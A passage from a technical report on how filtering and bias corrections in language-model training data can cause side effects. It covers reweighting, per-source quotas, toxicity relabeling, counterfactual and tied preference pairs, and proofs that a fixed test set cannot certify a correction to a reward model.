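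The compute estimate for the pilot runs depends on the assumption that the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, as it did in *DataDecide*. Compute then grows with the square of model size, so a model at 15 percent of full size takes about 2 percent as much compute to train. Six pilots with 150 million parameters each would take almost no compute compared with a 70-billion-parameter model, but they would predict its behavior much less accurately than larger pilots would.

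The false alarm rate for adding activations is unknown because Wang and colleagues counted changes below a threshold as no change, and adjusted that threshold for each model and task. For pilot runs, a 5 percent false alarm rate on each of five independent attributes means a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating the pilot with new seeds would expose most false alarms.

A standard test can also detect a real change unrelated to the filter's side effects, since any fine-tuning changes a model a little. Chen and colleagues measured this drift by training each model on six harmless sets of questions and answers. They counted a problem as real only if it clearly exceeded the drift.

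Reading the data takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it first, to get ideas about what to measure in the pilot. A wrong idea adds only one more measurement. Failing to anticipate a side effect is harder to fix, because a pilot run would reveal a new fondness for wolves, for example, only if someone asked the model about animals.

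## Can a side effect be removed without causing another?

A side effect can sometimes be removed without causing another, but the remedies researchers have tried all have drawbacks, and few studies measured enough to show whether a remedy solved the problem or replaced it with another. A developer can change how much weight each kept example gets in training, which examples the filter keeps, the labels used to train the filter, or what happens to text the filter rejects.

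### Giving some examples more weight

If a filter keeps 60 percent of the documents in a dialect and 95 percent of the others, the developer can restore the dialect's share by weighting each remaining dialect document by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, and every other document by 1. In training, the developer either multiplies the loss on each dialect document by 1.58 or shows the document to the model 1.58 times as often. If 100 of 10,000 original documents were in the dialect, the 60 that remain count as 95, alongside 9,405 others, which restores the original share of 1 percent.

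Weights can't restore the kinds of text that the filter removed. Suppose the dialect's 100 documents were half forum posts and half short stories, and the filter kept all 50 posts but only 10 stories. With a single weight for the dialect, posts count five times as much as stories in total. The developer could weight each story five times as heavily as each post, but the model would then depend heavily on ten stories. Statisticians measure this cost with the effective sample size,

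n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. Here it is (50 × 1 + 10 × 5)² / (50 × 1² + 10 × 5²), or about 33, so the 60 documents are worth only 33. If the filter had kept no stories at all, no weight would help.

The developer has to calculate the effective sample size for the dialect separately, because even extreme weights on a tiny group hardly change the figure for the whole collection. A weight of 1.58 on 60 documents, for example, lowers it only from 9,465 to about 9,445. In FineWeb-Edu, a classifier labeled only about 16,000 pages as African American English (AAE), and restoring their share would take a weight of about 30. A model that saw the same pages that often might memorize them. Many of the pages probably aren't in AAE, so the weight would also amplify the classifier's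 mistakes.

In 2022, OpenAI used weights to correct a side effect of filtering the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. Removing sexual and violent images had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and "man" by 6 percent. Models trained on the filtered images also drew women less often. OpenAI then trained a classifier to predict whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and gave more weight to the remaining images that looked typical of the unfiltered one. With these weights, the frequency of each word was within about 1 percent of its original value.

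This method only works if the classifier is imperfect. A filter with a fixed threshold doesn't change how common the kept images are relative to each other, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. A real classifier relies on broad features, such as whether the image shows a woman, so it may also give extra weight to the kept images that most resemble the removed ones, including mildly sexual or violent ones. Counting "woman" and "man" in the captions wouldn't reveal this side effect.

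### Quotas and separate thresholds

A developer can also set a quota for each source. In the invented audit, the helpfulness filter kept 60 percent of the forum answers and 20 percent of the chat answers. The last column below shows the result of keeping the top 40 percent of each instead, assuming that the kept answers within each source would have the same makeup as before.

| | Before filtering | One threshold | 40% of each source |
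|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (words) | 180 | 208 | 188 |
| Contains a list | 25% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Contains a hedge | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| Is a refusal | 4% | 1.25% | 2% |
| Number of answers in AAE | 400 | 88 | 138 |

The quota restores the mix of sources, which removes all of the increase in lists and much of the increase in length but does not affect hedging. To meet the quota, the developer must replace 10,000 forum answers with 10,000 chat answers that scored lower on helpfulness.

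A quota that makes a toxicity filter keep the same share of each source can let in abuse. Suppose a perfect filter screens 10,000 forum posts, 30 percent of them abusive, and 10,000 encyclopedia articles, 2 percent of them abusive. Without a quota, it keeps 7,000 posts and 9,800 articles. To keep the same total under the quota, it would have to keep 8,400 of each. It would then accept 1,400 abusive posts and discard 1,400 harmless articles.

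It makes more sense to keep the same share of harmless text from each dialect. If a classifier scores harmless African American English (AAE) too high, a higher threshold for AAE can compensate. But the developer then needs a sample of AAE texts that people who know the dialect have judged harmless. The developer also has to identify the dialect of every document to choose its threshold, which dialect classifiers do badly on web pages.

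### Correcting the labels

Classifiers often learn to flag a dialect from raters' labels, so the developer could correct those labels instead. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, 2020) tried this with a large collection of labeled tweets. Zhou used GPT-3 to translate the tweets in African American English into White-aligned English. If a toxicity classifier judged the translation of a tweet labeled toxic to be harmless, Zhou relabeled the original as harmless. Zhou then trained a new classifier on the corrected labels.

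Zhou compared this with two approaches that kept the original labels. One changed the training procedure so that the classifier would rely less on features such as swear words or dialect. The other trained the classifier on only a third of the tweets, leaving out those likely to teach it such shortcuts. Relabeling reduced false alarms on AAE the most. On a separate set of tweets by African American and white users, only relabeling narrowed the gap between the two groups.

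The method can only change labels from toxic to harmless, so it can't correct the labels on abusive AAE tweets that raters missed. A translation might also leave out an insult, which would make an abusive tweet look harmless. Zhou presented the method as a proof of concept and tested only the classifier, without using it to filter data for a language model.

Relabeling looks promising for preference data too, since swapping 1,000 LMArena votes made a reward model much better on safety questions without a clear loss on other subjects.

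### Pairs that separate length from content

Another remedy for preference data is to write new pairs of answers in which only one attribute varies. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one. They had a language model rewrite the answers, changing either the length or the content and keeping the other fixed.

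To test whether length had decided a comparison, the researchers rewrote one answer to match the other's length and had a reward model compare the two again. They counted a pair as biased if the winner changed in more than half of these comparisons, which happened for 47 percent of the pairs. The researchers had selected pairs that were likely to be biased, so this figure doesn't describe preference data in general. It may also be too high, since some answers could have lost because shortening removed something useful. An automatic check for changes in meaning passed more than 99 percent of the rewrites, so it may not have been very strict.

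For the biased pairs, Kim and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer the original loser over the rewritten winner. They also trained it to prefer an answer over a worse one of the same length. They then used RLHF to train a 3-billion-parameter language model. With the corrected reward model, its answers averaged 1,118 characters instead of 2,048, and its length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 19 to 37 percent.

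The reward model's own test results are less encouraging.

| Test of the reward model | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% | 50% |
| Difficult chat | 48.5% | 51.0% | 50% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% | 50% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% | 50% |
| Mathematics (four answers to choose from) | 35.0% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% | 50% |

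The researchers conclude that the correction didn't harm general performance. Average accuracy on the first four tests rose slightly, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell by more than 20 points, and the corrected reward model did little better than guessing on any test in the table. The language model may have improved mainly because the reward model had stopped favoring long answers, even though its scores still didn't measure quality well.

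Lamparth and colleagues point out that the last test also can't detect overcorrection, because the shorter answer is always the right one. A reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would score 100 percent.

### Pairs with no winner

Pairs that always have the same kind of winner can overcorrect, because they keep penalizing a feature after the model has stopped favoring it. That may be why the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected became worse at judging lists. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses ties instead. The two answers in a tie are equally good but differ in something that shouldn't matter, such as the number of emojis, and each is equally likely to be labeled "preferred".

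The researchers add the ties to ordinary preference data and train the language model with DPO, which gives every answer an implied reward based on how much training has raised its probability. If m is the difference in implied reward between the two answers, the average loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m is zero and the model has no preference. At m = 2 it is 1.13. Training on ties therefore pushes the model toward indifference, and the push stops once the model gets there.

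Moya and colleagues picked the ties with the largest differences in implied reward, because a model learns nothing from a tie if it already rates both options equally. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter model with two tasks, recommending a hotel and preferring safe answers to unsafe ones. Irrelevant features, such as the age of the hotel building or the number of emojis, usually went with the better option in the training data and the worse one in the test data.

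| Accuracy on the test data | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Safe answers | 59.3% | 68.4% |

These are large gains, but the researchers had planted the misleading features themselves and knew how to vary them without affecting quality. With real answers, it is hard to be sure that two versions are equally good. If a list makes an answer clearer, labeling the versions with and without it as tied teaches the model to ignore a real improvement. The researchers leave open how to construct reliable ties.

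Even a perfect tie can do harm, because a model can rely on several irrelevant features at once, and training it to ignore one combination of them can strengthen its reliance on another. In tests on artificial data, some ties increased the model's overall reliance on irrelevant features. The researchers derived a formula for the effect of each tie, and in these tests it correctly predicted whether that reliance would rise or fall 99.8 percent of the time.

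### Removing less text

A filter that removes less text causes fewer side effects to correct. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, removing individual tokens reduced a model's medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to its other abilities. One way to filter tokens is to leave them in the text but not train the model to predict them. In the sentence "He be working late most nights, so you'll probably get the damn report on Friday," such a filter could skip "damn," and the model could still learn the habitual "be" and the hedge "probably."

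This might work less well for toxicity, because it isn't obvious which tokens a filter should skip in an insult made of ordinary words, such as "people like you shouldn't be allowed to vote".

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) propose labeling toxic text instead of deleting it. They worked with old books and newspapers whose copyright had expired, which are too scarce to delete freely. Ordinary filters also misjudge these texts. In one newspaper collection, for example, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal. Their classifier scores each text from 0 to 3 for violence and for each of four kinds of prejudice, and the total determines what happens to the text.

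| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 and no others | Keep, with a warning that explains the problem |
| 7 or more | Rewrite without the toxic content |

A language model writes the warnings and the new versions. When a text contains only a hateful opinion, the model rewrites the whole text to oppose that opinion. A model trained on the rewritten texts could learn that a nineteenth-century newspaper argued for tolerance when it actually argued against it.

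Arnett and colleagues don't report training a language model on the treated text. The best evidence for this kind of remedy comes from Maini and colleagues, who found that compliance with harmful requests dropped after they added rewritten harmful text.

Labels can also carry a classifier's bias into the model. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless AAE, more of that text will come with a warning. The dialect stays in the training data, but the model may learn to treat it as a sign of danger.

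### Why a fixed test can't certify a correction

The length penalty that made a small model overconfident had looked successful when judged by answer length and a multiple-choice test. Testing the reward model more thoroughly beforehand might not have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can guarantee that developers will find such a problem, even if they know the true quality of every answer in the set.

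The proof uses an imaginary case in which every answer has a length, a level of confidence and a level of quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. Only quality matters, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality. The three attributes are unrelated in the test set, so the correction looks perfect. The reward no longer depends on length, and it depends on the other two attributes as much as before.

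RLHF then reweights the answers of a particular language model, in which the attributes may be related. If the attributes are normally distributed, removing length from the reward changes average confidence by −Cov(length, confidence) / β and average quality by −Cov(length, quality) / β, according to the covariance formula for RLHF. The table shows these changes for four language models, with β = 1.

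| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | One bias replaces another |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four cases, so every possible test score is the same too. Only the language model differs. (In the published proof, length and confidence have a covariance of +0.5 in the two middle cases, so confidence falls. The researchers count a change in either direction as a new bias, which is a generous definition. Reversing the sign makes confidence rise, as it did in the length-penalty experiment, and the proof still works.)

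The theorem shows that a fixed test can fail, but not how often. It also requires the test answers to differ from those the language model would write. If the test answers are sampled from the model, the developer can reweight them by exp(reward/β) to estimate the outcome, though the estimate will be poor if RLHF favors answers that the model rarely gives. Fixed tests are also useful in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance under best-of-n and 0.61 with performance under RLHF.

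According to a second theorem, measuring the trained model's own answers with and without the correction is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This is true almost by definition, because the outcomes are defined by changes in those answers. It still makes clear that developers need to measure the quality of the new answers and every other attribute they care about. The guarantee doesn't cover attributes they don't measure, and it requires a better measure of quality than the multiple-choice test used in the length-penalty experiment.

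### Two corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias. The first, a calibration, fits a curve that predicts reward from length across the answers to many prompts, then subtracts the predicted reward from each score. The second finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. The researchers applied both corrections to five reward models, each picking the best of 64 answers to each prompt.

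The calibration worked by its own standard, reducing the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on a set of general instructions. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. After calibration, four of the five reward models favored shorter answers to these instructions, and all five favored longer answers to a set of school mathematics problems.

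The next table shows how often a judge preferred answers picked with the corrected scores over those picked with the original scores, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Calibration | Removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion parameters | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8 billion | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion | 48.2% | 51.7% |
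| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Most of these effects are small, but the second correction did better on four of the five models, probably because it was designed around answers to the same prompt. The Allen Institute's model did worse with both corrections. It was the only one that had already slightly favored shorter answers to the same instruction, so it may not have needed correcting. With the calibration, it also picked correct answers to fewer mathematics problems, 67.9 percent instead of 71.5 percent. The retest shows that a correction can fail, but not whether another bias replaced the first, because the researchers didn't measure confidence, hedging or refusals in the selected answers.

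They then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, answers got worse in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the retest. Twelve reported better answers but didn't measure enough other attributes to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers. None had enough evidence to show a clean success by the researchers' demanding standard, though some of the corrections may well have worked.

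### Does this apply to data filters?

The closest case to filtering in the review is balancing preference data by length, which worked for Singhal and colleagues on Stack but not on WebGPT. Lamparth and colleagues cite a later attempt on WebGPT that lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 3.2 points. But after RLHF, GPT-4o preferred the answers from the balanced data in 25 percent of comparisons and the others in 45 percent. The model's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before RLHF, so balancing seems to have replaced a bias toward long answers with one toward short answers.

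The first theorem covers corrections that change a reward directly. The researchers expect it to extend to corrections made in the training data but haven't proved that it does. The second theorem does extend to those corrections, because it only requires comparing two trained models.

An experiment on pretraining filters by Mohri and colleagues supports much the same conclusion as the first theorem. Most of the filters helped the smallest model and hurt the larger ones, which no one could have predicted by auditing the text alone.

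A developer who reweights, relabels or sets quotas should repeat the pilot run with three versions of the data: a random sample, the filtered data and the corrected data. The developer should also measure the attributes that the original filter left unchanged, because the correction may have changed them.
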